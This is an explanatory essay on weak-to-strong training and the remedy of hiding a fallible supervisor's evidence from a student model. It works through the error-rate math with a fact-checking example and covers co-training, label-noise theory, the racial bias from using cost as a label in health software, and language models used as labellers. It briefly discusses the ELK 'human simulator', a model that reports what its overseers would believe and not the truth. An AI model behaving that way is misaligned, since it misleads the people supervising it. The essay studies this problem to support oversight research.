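# Hiding the supervisor's evidence from a student model so that it cannot learn the supervisor's errors

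## The problem and the proposed remedy

Weak-to-strong training means training a capable machine-learning model, the student, on labels from a less capable supervisor, which can be a person, a written rule or a smaller model. Researchers study it because people already struggle to check some of what AI systems produce, such as very long programs, and will probably struggle more as the systems improve.

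A fallible supervisor gives the student a mix of correct and mistaken labels without marking which are which. A student trained on these labels may learn the task the supervisor was attempting and become better at it than the supervisor, or it may learn to predict what the supervisor would say, including the mistakes. Training on the labels alone does not favor the first outcome, because accurately predicting the supervisor fits the labels at least as well as giving the correct answers.

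The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, presented a well-known version of this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which describes a model that predicts what a camera will show. The model has information that someone has tampered with the camera, but the people who evaluate its predictions see nothing wrong on the screen. If they train it to answer questions, it might report the tampering, or it might report what a person watching the screen would believe. *Prizes for ELK proposals* calls the first result "direct translation" and the second the "human simulator".

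One proposed remedy is to leave the evidence that misled the supervisor out of the student's input. Without that evidence, the student cannot predict the supervisor's mistakes. To the student they are random noise, which, unlike a pattern, averages out over many examples.

### Small models as supervisors

The standard experiment on weak-to-strong training comes from OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, let small language models stand in for fallible people. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels (fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a particular task), had it label fresh examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. For comparison they fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. Their measure, the performance gap recovered (PGR), places the student between the two:

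PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

With a supervisor at 60% accuracy and a ceiling of 90%, a student at 75% has a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.5. The research group EleutherAI points out in its replication on open models that a student that copies its supervisor perfectly has a PGR of 0.

The students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, but the size of the improvement depended heavily on the task. On 22 language datasets, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model of about GPT-2's ability typically recovered around half of the gap. On chess puzzles, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were similar in size. On reward modelling, where the model predicts which of several chatbot replies a person would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. Burns and colleagues also added a training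 term that rewards confident predictions even where they contradict the label. This term raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student.

They then measured how much the students copied their supervisors. A perfect student agrees with a 70%-accurate supervisor exactly 70% of the time, so any agreement above that means shared errors. Students trained without the extra term often agreed with their supervisors noticeably more than the supervisors' accuracy. When student and supervisor differed greatly in size, the student's accuracy against the correct labels tended to rise and then fall during the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment requires the correct labels.

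Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller students did. Burns and colleagues warned against relying on this result, because their students had no particular practice at predicting small language models, while future models trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting human judgments. Model supervisors may also become easier to imitate, because *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that different models' mistakes are becoming more similar as capability rises.

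Many explanations of why students do not simply copy their supervisors point to a limit on the student. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) cites a theory in which the student does better because it cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study linear regression in which the student and supervisor have the same capacity and follow the same training rule. The student outperforms the supervisor only when the number of supervisor labels falls in an intermediate range, because it misses the signal with too few labels and learns the supervisor's noise with too many.

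Other accounts start from what the student has already learned. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove for a simplified network that weak labels can bring out features acquired in earlier training. EleutherAI offers a Bayesian explanation in which the labels are stronger evidence for the supervisor's habits than for the truth, but the student starts with a higher prior on the truth. Enough data overcomes such a prior. More labels and better students may therefore weaken whatever protection a developer gets from the student's limits or its starting point.

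By 2026 scores on small benchmarks had risen sharply. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 on a chat-preference task after spending seven days tuning four earlier methods. Nine AI agents working in parallel then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), but a trial of one of their methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, gave no statistically significant gain. The agents could also submit unlimited predictions to a scorer that held the correct labels, which a developer doesn't have when the supervisor is the best judge available. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes the supervisor's role by having the weak model suggest revisions instead of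 supplying labels. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) describes students that still become confidently wrong in the supervisor's blind spots. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests related methods that use either no labels or only labels on easy examples. Most of them followed the most prominent feature in the data, such as political leaning, instead of the one specified in the prompt.

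### Errors a student can and cannot predict

In an appendix to their 2023 paper, Burns and colleagues report the experiment most directly relevant to hiding the supervisor's evidence. They held the accuracy of the labels fixed and varied how easily the student could predict the errors in them.

In the simplest version, both supervisor and student were linear classifiers on features that a language model had extracted from science questions. The student used all of the supervisor's features and more, so it could reproduce every decision the supervisor made. It was only a little more accurate than the supervisor and copied many of its errors. Burns and colleagues then replaced the supervisor's labels with correct ones, flipping enough at random to match the supervisor's accuracy exactly. A student trained on these labels was substantially more accurate than they were. In a mixed case, they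 added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student was about as accurate as that supervisor's original labels, having removed the random errors and kept the predictable ones.

Similar differences appeared with full language models. When the longest prompts were given wrong labels, which is an easy rule to learn, students picked up the errors much faster than they picked up a small model's errors. When labels were flipped at random, accuracy often kept improving throughout training. The most extreme test added the supervisor's verdict to every prompt, so students could imitate the supervisor by copying it. Average PGR dropped to 0.002, from around 0.2 on the original tasks. With the confidence term, PGR was 0.046, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks.

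Random errors do little harm to a student that gives the likelier answer. If a quarter of the labels on some kind of example are wrong at random, the correct label is still the likelier one by three to one. A student that drew its answers at random in proportion to the labels it had seen would instead make errors at a similar rate. *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, an essay on the same research, raises this worry with the example of a textbook full of typos. A reader who cannot predict the typos might still treat them as random noise and produce typos at a similar rate.

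Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a more general version for linear students and squared error. The student inherits the components of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in each of two possible worlds, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. They also prove that unlabelled data alone, however much there is, cannot in general determine which supervisor a student should learn from. Some correct labels are necessary, and providing them is one use for an audit sample, a small set of examples that a trusted method has labelled correctly.

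Burns and colleagues were cautious about the results with random flips, noting that it is trivial to pick error structures from which students generalise well. People's errors are not random, and a capable student may find what causes them.

### Taking the evidence away

In the main experiments of 2023, the supervisor and the student read the same text, so the large student model had access to whatever misled the small supervisor. Whether the student can predict an error depends on the information it is given. A developer who cannot change the supervisor's errors can often change the student's input.

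Take a fact-checker who labels news claims as true or false. The checker telephones a source and also weighs the reputation of the outlet that published the claim. The student sees only the wording of the claim. The checker is too trusting of reputable outlets and too suspicious of obscure ones:

| Outlet | True claims the checker rejects | False claims the checker passes |
|---|---|---|
| Reputable | 10% | 50% |
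| Obscure | 30% | 10% |
| Overall | 20% | 30% |

The two kinds of outlet are equally common, and for simplicity we assume they are equally often right, so the overall rates are averages of the rates for each kind. The miss rate, a, is the chance that the checker rejects a true claim, which is (0.1 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.2. The false-alarm rate, b, is the chance that it passes a false claim, which is (0.5 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.3.

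Suppose first that the developer leaves the outlet's name in the student's input. One claim comes from a reputable outlet and, judging by its wording, has a 10% chance of being true. The checker will pass it with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54. Another claim comes from an obscure outlet and has a 70% chance of being true, and the checker will pass it with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.52. A student that predicts the checker perfectly therefore gives the higher score to the claim that is probably false, and more data or a better student makes this ordering more certain.

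Now take the outlet's name away. Some notation makes clear what has to hold for this to help.

- Y, the truth, is the correct label, which for most training examples nobody knows. Here it is whether the claim is true.
- S, the supervisor's evidence, is everything the supervisor used to decide the label. Here it is the phone call and the outlet's reputation.
- X, the student's view, is the part of each example that the student receives as input. Here it is the wording.

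S and X are independent given the truth if, for anyone who already knows the correct label, S tells nothing further about X and X tells nothing further about S. In symbols:

P(S, X | Y) = P(S | Y) × P(X | Y)

This still allows S and X to be related through the truth. Learning depends on that relation, because the student can learn only if true claims tend to read differently from false ones and sources tend to confirm the true ones.

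The checker decides from S alone, so if the condition holds, it rejects a true claim 20% of the time and passes a false one 30% of the time, regardless of how the claim reads. Such label errors are called class-conditional noise because their rate depends on the correct label and not on anything the student sees. The outlet still causes the errors, but the student cannot tell which claims are mislabeled as a result. With noise this mild, a student that fits the labels well still ranks claims by how likely they are to be true.

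The condition is a strong one. Leakage is information in the student's view from which the withheld evidence can be guessed, beyond what the correct label already gives away. Reputable outlets may share a house style, with careful attributions and few exclamation marks. A student that recognises the style can work out the kind of outlet, and the 0.54 and 0.52 come back. Nor is the outlet the only worry. The checker has to know what a claim asserts in order to ask about it, and sources may be franker about football than about fraud. If so, the phone call goes wrong more often on some subjects than on others, and the wording shows the subject. (Burns and colleagues use "pretraining leakage" for something else, the presence of human-level answers in the text from which a model first learned.)

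### Three ways to separate the evidence

A developer can remove the supervisor's cues from the student's input. For the fact-checker, that means deleting the outlet's name, the byline and the link. This takes little effort and works on labels that already exist. But the developer must know which cues the supervisor used, and people are not always good at reporting what swayed them. Removal is even harder in text, because the same fact often appears in several places.

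A developer can instead choose a supervisor who works from other evidence. A checker who telephones sources and never sees the finished article cannot be misled by its prose. The developer needs no list of cues to delete, but has to plan before anyone labels anything and find evidence that is informative about the truth and absent from the text. Separate evidence does not rule out shared errors, since a claim can be so technical that both its wording and the source's answer mislead. In the running example, the developer combines both approaches by using the phone call as outside evidence and withholding the outlet.

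The developer can also wait for an outcome. If the claim is that a factory will close by June, the developer can label it in July using a record that nobody had when the claim appeared. This works for forecasts, but not for disputed claims about the past that no later event will settle.

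## Why independent errors leave the ranking intact

If the supervisor's errors are independent of the student's view given the truth, the chance that the supervisor labels an example positive is a linear function of the chance that the truth is positive. If its slope is positive, a student that predicts the labels perfectly also ranks the examples correctly.

### From the label back to the truth

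Write L for the supervisor's label (1 for positive, 0 for negative) and t for the true chance, meaning the chance that Y is positive given the student's view X. A positive label can come about in two ways. Either the truth is positive and the supervisor gets it right, or the truth is negative and the supervisor raises a false alarm:

P(L = 1 | X) = P(L = 1 | Y = 1, X) × t + P(L = 1 | Y = 0, X) × (1 − t)

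This holds for any supervisor. Now add independence. The supervisor decides from S, and once the truth is fixed, S has no connection with X. X therefore drops out of the two probabilities on the right. The first becomes 1 − a, where a is the miss rate, and the second becomes b, the false-alarm rate:

P(L = 1 | X) = (1 − a) × t + b × (1 − t) = b + (1 − a − b) × t

The argument requires only the label, not everything in S, to be independent of X given the truth. The fact-checker's notes can therefore include details of the article's wording, as long as those details never affect the verdict.

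The fact-checker has a miss rate of 0.2 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3, so the student's score is 0.3 + 0.5t, where t is the probability that the claim is true. A claim with a 10% chance of being true scores 0.35, and one with a 70% chance scores 0.65. With the outlet's name in the input, the same two claims scored 0.54 and 0.52, so the less likely claim ranked higher.

The slope, 1 − a − b, is positive when the two error rates add up to less than 1. If they add up to exactly 1, the checker passes true and false claims equally often, so every claim gets the same score. If they add up to more than 1, the slope is negative and the student ranks claims in reverse order.

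The right cut-off for the scores also moves. A claim is more likely true than false when t is above 0.5, which corresponds to a score above 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55. A developer who kept the cut-off at 0.5 would pass claims with t as low as 0.4.

Suppose that half of all claims are true and that a claim's wording always implies either a 0.1 or a 0.9 probability that it is true. The student's scores are then 0.35 and 0.75. With a cut-off of 0.55, it rejects the first kind of claim and passes the second, and it is right 90% of the time. The checker supervising it is right on 80% of true claims and 70% of false ones, or 75% overall. The student does better because the wording contains information that the checker never used, and the checker's labels are accurate enough for the student to learn which wordings go with true claims. The student cannot exceed 90%, because the wording leaves a 10% chance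 of error on every claim.

This student agrees with the checker only 70% of the time, counting the cases where both are right and those where both are wrong (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7). A developer who judged the student by this agreement rate would badly underrate it.

### The price in data

To learn that one kind of wording is more trustworthy than another, the student must detect a difference in how often the two kinds receive positive labels. Label noise multiplies every such difference by 1 − a − b. Random fluctuation in the observed rates falls only with the square root of the number of examples, so a difference half as large takes four times as many examples to detect. The data needed therefore grows roughly as 1/(1 − a − b)², which is a fourfold increase for the fact-checker and a hundredfold increase for error rates that add up to 0.9.

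The rule is accurate for close comparisons between claims that, judging by their wording, are about as likely to be true as false. For claims with true chances of 0.1 and 0.9, correct labels would vary little but the checker's labels would vary much more, so the factor is closer to nine. Formal guarantees on sample size also assume some knowledge of the noise. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) analyses errors at a single common rate for a learner that knows an upper limit on that rate, then shows how to estimate the limit from a separate set of examples.

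The same threshold appears in reinforcement learning, where a model tries out answers and an automatic checker rewards the ones it accepts. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models this training with fixed rates of false acceptance and false rejection. In this idealised analysis, wrong answers die out when the slope, known in statistics as Youden's index, is positive. Noise then changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. At zero the model drifts, and below zero wrong answers take over. Experiments in the paper with a small language model on Python programming tasks, using artificial noise, matched the predicted boundary at zero.

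Results from real training runs only partly match the theory. Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of faulty reward checkers in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning. In one study, a model trained with flipped rewards on 40% of the questions improved from about 5% to 72% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76% with clean rewards. But a Llama model in the same study collapsed at 30% flips, where the slope is still 0.4 and the theory predicts only a delay. Gupta and Joshi also report that false acceptances do more damage than false rejections at the same slope, and that a delay can become a permanent loss when the training budget is fixed.

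In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) ran arithmetic experiments with errors that were random in the sense used here. They found that moderate noise delayed training but left final performance much the same.

### A weak predictor as the supervisor

The central theorem comes from Blum and Mitchell (1998), *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*. They considered examples with two views, such as the words on a web page and the words in the links pointing to it. They proved that if the views are independent given the true label, even a poor predictor on one view can supply the labels for training an excellent predictor on the other.

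The first predictor must be "weakly useful", meaning that it marks more than a negligible share of examples as positive and that an example it marks is noticeably more likely to be positive than an average example. The paper's example is the word "handouts" as a sign that a page is the home page of a university course. The second view must allow learning from labels with random errors, in the standard sense that an algorithm can, with high probability, find a nearly correct rule in a reasonable time. By the theorem, if both conditions hold, unlabelled examples alone are enough to reach any desired accuracy.

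The proof works out the error rates of the weak predictor. Let p be the share of all examples that are positive, c the share that the predictor marks, and q the share of marked examples that really are positive. Bayes' rule gives:

a = 1 − qc/p

b = (1 − q)c/(1 − p)

a + b = 1 − c(q − p)/(p(1 − p))

Independence makes these rates the same whatever the second view contains, so the predictor's marks are labels with class-conditional noise. A weakly useful predictor has c above zero and q above p, which keeps the sum of the rates below 1.

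To see how weak the predictor can be, suppose that 20% of pages are course home pages, that "handouts" appears on 5% of all pages, and that half of those are course home pages. Labelling pages by this word would miss 87.5% of the course home pages and wrongly mark about 3% of the others. These error rates add up to about 0.91, so the slope is a little over 0.09. The student can still learn, but by the rule above it needs over a hundred times as much data as it would with correct labels.

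A miss rate of 87.5% would have fallen outside earlier results, which required each error rate to be below one half. Blum and Mitchell therefore needed a lemma showing that only the sum of the two rates must be below 1. The method is to add random errors until the two rates are equal. The fact-checker's false-alarm rate is 30% and its miss rate is 20%, so the developer flips a random one in eleven of its positive labels to negative, which brings both rates to about 27%. Any algorithm that tolerates a single common error rate can then be used. The common rate is below one half exactly when the original two add up to less than 1. For the word "handouts", where the developer would flip negative labels instead, it is about 47%.

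The lemma still applies if the developer doesn't know the error rates. The learner trains a candidate rule for each possible number of flips and compares the candidates on a separate test set.

In the terms used here, the weak predictor is the supervisor and the second view is the student's. Besides independence, the theorem assumes that each view is enough by itself to determine the correct label, which is why the second predictor can reach any accuracy. The wording of a news claim is not enough to determine its label, so the student in the example stops at 90%.

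Blum and Mitchell also had doubts about independence. At first it looked somewhat plausible to them, since one person writes a page and somebody else links to it. Then they observed that their own theorem shows why it is "not really so plausible after all". If each view settles the label and the views are otherwise unrelated, then any text found on positive pages can occur with any link text found on positive pages, and never with link text from negative ones. The unlabelled pairs fall into two blocks, and all that remains is to find out which block is the positive one. A weak hint is enough for that. Real data rarely makes learning so easy, so the assumption that delivers this much is probably false for most pairs of views, at least in its exact form. (Co-training still helped in their own trial on web pages.)

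### What noisy labels can and cannot measure

The linear formula preserves only the order of the scores. Two common measures depend only on what it preserves. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Balanced error is the average of the error rates on positives and negatives.

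Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved that each of these, when computed on noisy labels, is a straight-line function of its true value. For AUC:

AUC on noisy labels = (1 − α − β) × true AUC + (α + β)/2

Here α is the share of positively labelled examples that are really negative, and β is the share of negatively labelled examples that are really positive. They differ from a and b, which are the rates of wrong labels within each true class. Of the claims the fact-checker passes, 27% are false, and of those it rejects, 22% are true, so the slope is about 0.51. For the student with 90% accuracy, measuring against the checker's labels instead of the truth lowers the AUC from 0.90 to 0.70 and raises the balanced error from 0.10 to 0.30. Every student's figures move toward 0.5 by the same proportion, so a developer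 can compare two students on the supervisor's labels and pick the better one without knowing any error rates.

Plain accuracy can rank students wrongly. Suppose half the claims are true, and a much more cautious checker rejects 60% of the true claims and passes 10% of the false ones. A perfect student agrees with this checker 65% of the time, while a student that rejects everything agrees 75% of the time, so choosing by agreement would select the useless student. Balanced error, computed on the same labels, ranks them correctly, at 0.30 for the perfect student and 0.50 for the useless one.

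Menon and colleagues give evidence that balanced error is essentially the only classification measure that a developer can optimise on corrupted labels without knowing anything about the corruption. They consider a very general kind of corruption, and other measures can also work in narrower cases. For instance, if the miss rate and the false-alarm rate are equal, the correct cut-off stays at 0.5 and the developer can optimise ordinary accuracy too.

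With unequal error rates, the cut-off for ordinary accuracy is (1 − a + b)/2. This gives 0.55 for the original fact-checker but 0.25 for the cautious one, whose student never scores a claim above 0.4. A developer who left the cut-off at 0.5 would therefore reject every claim, even though the ranking was perfect. The cut-off for balanced error is easier to find, because it is the overall share of positive labels. If only 20% of claims were true, the original checker would pass 40% of all claims, and a score of 0.4 would correspond to a 20% chance of being true. A cut-off of 0.4 would then pass the claims that are likelier than average to be true.

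Independent errors make the student's scores miscalibrated. If the scores were calibrated, three in four claims scored 0.75 would be true, but here nine in ten are. All of the scores lie between 0.3 and 0.8, even when the wording makes it certain whether a claim is true. Converting them back to probabilities requires a and b, which the developer has to estimate. A developer who needs only a cut-off can skip that step. Haddad (2022), in *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise*, recommends training the ranking on the noisy labels and setting the cut-off on a small set of correct ones. An audit sample could supply the correct labels.

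All of this describes a student that fits the labels perfectly. A student that fits them less well may not rank examples correctly, partly because of the usual training objective. Logistic loss, the standard penalty for a model that outputs probabilities, grows without limit as the model becomes more confident in an answer that the label contradicts. Haddad shows that when a quarter of the labels are wrong, a student with a perfect ranking and extreme confidence can have a worse loss than one that scores examples at random but keeps its scores near the middle. The best possible student under logistic loss still ranks correctly, but before a student reaches that point, a lower loss does not reliably mean a better ranking.

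Symmetric losses avoid this problem because the penalties for an answer and its opposite always add up to the same total, so label errors rescale the average penalty and shift it by a constant. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, proved that the student that minimises a symmetric loss on noisy labels also minimises it on correct ones, both for AUC and for balanced error. With other losses, an extra term appears, and the student that is best on noisy labels may not be best on correct ones. However, a symmetric loss yields no probabilities, and most symmetric losses are harder to optimise.

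### When the error rates depend on the input

Suppose now that independence fails and the supervisor makes more errors on some inputs than on others. The formula keeps its shape, but a and b become functions of the student's view:

P(L = 1 | X) = b(X) + (1 − a(X) − b(X)) × t

Each example now has its own line, and the order of the scores depends on how the lines differ. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, worked out when the ranking survives. The two rates must add up to less than 1 for every example, and three further conditions must hold:

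- The error rates depend on the input only through a score that puts examples in the same order as their true chances.
- Both rates are highest where the true chance is one half and do not rise toward either end.
- The miss rate minus the false-alarm rate never increases as the true chance rises.

The first two conditions describe a supervisor who errs most on the hard cases, which is a reasonable picture of a careful human annotator. The ranking can fail without the third condition, even though it looks like a technicality. The table gives one pair of claims for each of three error patterns. In each pair, the less likely claim should have the lower score.

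| Pattern of errors | Less likely claim | More likely claim | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most errors on doubtful claims | true chance 0.55, score 0.51 | true chance 0.90, score 0.82 | kept |
| More errors on likelier claims | true chance 0.70, score 0.56 | true chance 0.90, score 0.54 | reversed |
| False alarms only on claims that are probably false | true chance 0.45, score 0.67 | true chance 0.55, score 0.55 | reversed |

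In the first row, the checker gets 40% of the doubtful claims wrong and 10% of the likely ones, whether they are true or false. All three conditions hold. The second row adapts a counterexample from the 2016 paper, in which both error rates equal half the true chance. The checker mislabels 35% of claims like the first and 45% of claims like the second, so its labels on the likelier claim are closer to random.

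Both scores in that row are still above 0.5, as expected. If each example's miss rate and false-alarm rate are equal and below one half, its label is more likely right than wrong, so a cut-off of 0.5 still classifies the claims correctly, but the ranking fails. Class-conditional noise has nearly the opposite effect, preserving the ranking but moving the cut-off. Balanced error is no longer protected either, because its cut-off now depends on each example's error rate.

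The third row breaks only the third condition. Its checker never rejects a true claim. It passes 40% of the false claims whose wording makes them look more likely false than true, and no other false claims. These false alarms cause the doubtful claim to rank above the better one. If the checker made misses on claims with such wording instead of false alarms, the order would hold.

The running example fails the first condition when the input includes the outlet's name, because two claims that are equally likely to be true get different scores if they come from different kinds of outlet.

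How much this matters depends on how well the student can tell from its input whether a claim is true. Suppose the wording always made this certain, and the outlet's name stayed in the input. True claims would score 0.9 from reputable outlets and 0.7 from obscure ones, and false claims would score 0.5 and 0.1. Every true claim would still rank above every false one. The reversal in the running example came from claims whose wording left their truth in doubt. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* reports a related result that when a perfect rule exists, even malicious label errors are no harder to learn from than random ones, in terms of the number of examples needed.

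## Telling harmless supervisor errors from harmful ones

A developer has to find out what kind of mistakes the supervisor makes before deciding what to withhold. Economists have long studied a version of this problem, because the surveys and records they analyse also contain mistakes. Errors unrelated to the inputs mostly reduce precision, while errors that vary with the inputs give a wrong answer however much data there is.

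### Errors in a numerical label

Suppose the fact-checker scores the accuracy of whole articles from 0 to 100. Write each score as the truth plus an error, u:

L = Y + u

An analyst wants to know how accuracy changes with some feature X, such as the number of sources an article names, and fits a straight line. The slope of that line is the covariance of X and the outcome (how far they rise and fall together) divided by the variance of X (how widely it spreads). Covariances add up, so using L in place of Y gives:

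Cov(X, L)/Var(X) = Cov(X, Y)/Var(X) + Cov(X, u)/Var(X)

The first term on the right is the correct slope and the second is the bias. If the error is unrelated to X, the bias is zero and only precision suffers. With n articles, the variance of the estimated slope is roughly

(Var(e) + Var(u))/(n × Var(X))

where e is the scatter of the true scores around the line. If the checker's errors vary as much as that scatter does, the analyst needs twice as many articles for the same precision.

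For example, suppose articles that name no sources have an average accuracy of 60 and articles that name five have an average of 80. The correct slope is 4 points per source. A checker who is off by 10 points in a random direction still produces averages of 60 and 80, given enough articles. A checker who scores every article 5 points too high produces 65 and 85, so the slope is still 4. But a checker who is impressed by named sources and adds a point for each one produces 60 and 85. The slope is then 5, and checking more articles makes the analyst more confident in that slope without correcting it.

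Bound, Brown and Mathiowetz (2001) write that most discussions of measurement error assume it is classical, meaning uncorrelated with the true value of the variable, with the true values of the other variables in the model, and with any errors in measuring those. In *Measurement error in survey data*, they examine whether standard economic data satisfy this assumption.

An error that depends on the true value is usually related to the inputs as well. For example, a checker who dislikes extreme scores might move every article's score 30% of the way toward the average. This lowers the scores of accurate articles and raises those of inaccurate ones. Because accurate articles also name more sources, the slope of score against number of sources falls from 4 to 2.8.

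### Errors in a yes/no label

Any errors a supervisor makes in yes/no labels are non-classical, meaning that they depend on the truth. If the claim is true (Y = 1), the label can only be right or too low, so the error u is 0 or −1. If the claim is false (Y = 0), u is 0 or +1. The average error is −a for true claims and +b for false ones, where a is the miss rate and b is the false-alarm rate.

If the two rates are the same for every kind of claim, the linear formula of the previous section applies, and the errors shrink the slope:

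slope on the labels = (1 − a − b) × correct slope

Suppose 70% of claims with a direct quotation are true, compared with 30% of claims without one. The correct difference is 40 percentage points. If the fact-checker's overall error rates apply to both groups, it passes 65% of the first and 45% of the second, which halves the difference to 20 points.

In *Misclassification of the dependent variable in a discrete-response setting*, Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton (1998) drew economists' attention to the bias that mislabelled outcomes cause in the coefficients of logit and probit models, the usual regressions for yes/no outcomes. A larger sample does not remove this bias, but the modified estimator they proposed corrects for the errors.

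Such corrections are risky when the error rates differ between kinds of claim. In the running example, half of the claims from each kind of outlet are true, so the difference between them should be zero. But the checker passes 70% of claims from reputable outlets and 40% of claims from obscure ones. An analyst who assumed constant error rates would think that the checker's errors had halved the real difference, and would wrongly double the 30-point gap to 60.

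Meyer and Mittag (2017), in *Misclassification in binary choice models*, found the same danger in real data. They showed that estimates are usually still biased toward zero when the errors are related to the inputs. But wrongly restricting how the errors vary with the inputs made the bias worse for every estimator they examined.

For a yes/no label it is therefore not enough to ask whether the error is correlated with the inputs. Errors at constant rates are correlated with any input that helps to predict the truth, and they leave the ranking intact. A small change to the bias formula separates the two effects. Let v be the part of the error that remains after subtracting the average error for claims with the same correct label. Then:

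slope on the labels = (1 − a − b) × correct slope + Cov(X, v)/Var(X)

The first term is the correct slope, scaled down. The second is zero if X makes no difference to how the supervisor treats true claims or how it treats false ones. The whole effect was in the first term for quotations and in the second for outlets, and a student that sees the outlet will learn that effect.

### When cost stood in for illness

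A label can be recorded accurately and still be systematically wrong about what the developer cares about. American health systems use commercial software to choose patients with complex illnesses for programs that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. One widely used product predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year and used the prediction as a measure of need. But Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) that the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients.

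"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" examined data from 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients had medical costs that were $1,801 lower per year on average. If cost is used as the label for illness, the label's error therefore depends on the patient's race.

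The software reproduced the error. Patients at or above the 97th percentile of predicted risk qualified automatically for the program. At that cut-off, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it until the gap closed, which raised the share of Black patients in the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

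Checking the predictions against the label would not have exposed any of this. In the top 5% of predicted risk, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059, so the software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but cost was the wrong quantity to predict.

The developer had also left race out of the inputs, but they still included a year of insurance claims, with diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. Someone who has trouble getting to a doctor tends to have a thin record this year and low costs next year, so the record can predict the error in the label even without race as an input. Two years earlier, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) had argued more generally, in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, that health data measure both outcomes and inputs imperfectly, and that algorithms trained on them can reproduce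 and even magnify errors in human judgment. Hiding a supervisor's evidence works worst when the same cause distorts both the label and what the student sees.

What did help was a different label. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, again without race, and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest predicted risk:

| Label used in training | Black patients in the highest-risk group | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
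|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The three labels produced very different groups of patients, even though all three look like reasonable measures of need and the models' predictions were highly correlated. The manufacturer confirmed the original bias on its own data from 3.7 million patients, then worked with the researchers to try a label that combined health and cost. At equal risk scores, this label cut the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758.

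### Labels made by language models

Social scientists now often use language models to label thousands of documents, then use those labels as the outcome in a regression. This is close to weak-to-strong training, with the language model as the supervisor and the regression as a very simple student.

In *Large Language Models*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) apply the bias formula to regressions that use a model's labels as the outcome. The bias in the coefficients is exactly what you would get by regressing the model's errors on the same inputs. High accuracy limits this bias but does not remove it, because a few errors that correlate with an input can still move its coefficient. They prove that a model's labels give unbiased coefficients in every possible regression only if they match the trusted measurement everywhere.

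They tested the practice by having four OpenAI models sort 10,000 bills from the US Congress by policy area, using a variety of prompts. The estimated relations between a bill's topic and its sponsor, such as whether Democrats sponsor more health bills, varied substantially with the model and the prompt. The models are no longer current, but the proof applies to any imperfect model.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, show in a simulation how little overall accuracy says about bias. They generated 10,000 patient records in which a new drug raised the risk of a side effect, with a true logistic coefficient of 1. Three imaginary annotators then labelled the records:

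| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of side effects in patients on the drug, 1% in the others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of side effects in patients on the drug, 30% in the others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator did the least damage. The contrast is even sharper for a student, because random flips at this rate would not change its ranking at all. A student trained on the second annotator's labels, and told who took the drug, would give a patient on the drug with a 50% chance of a side effect a score of 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. It would give a patient not on the drug with a 40% chance a score of 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396, ranking the lower-risk patient higher.

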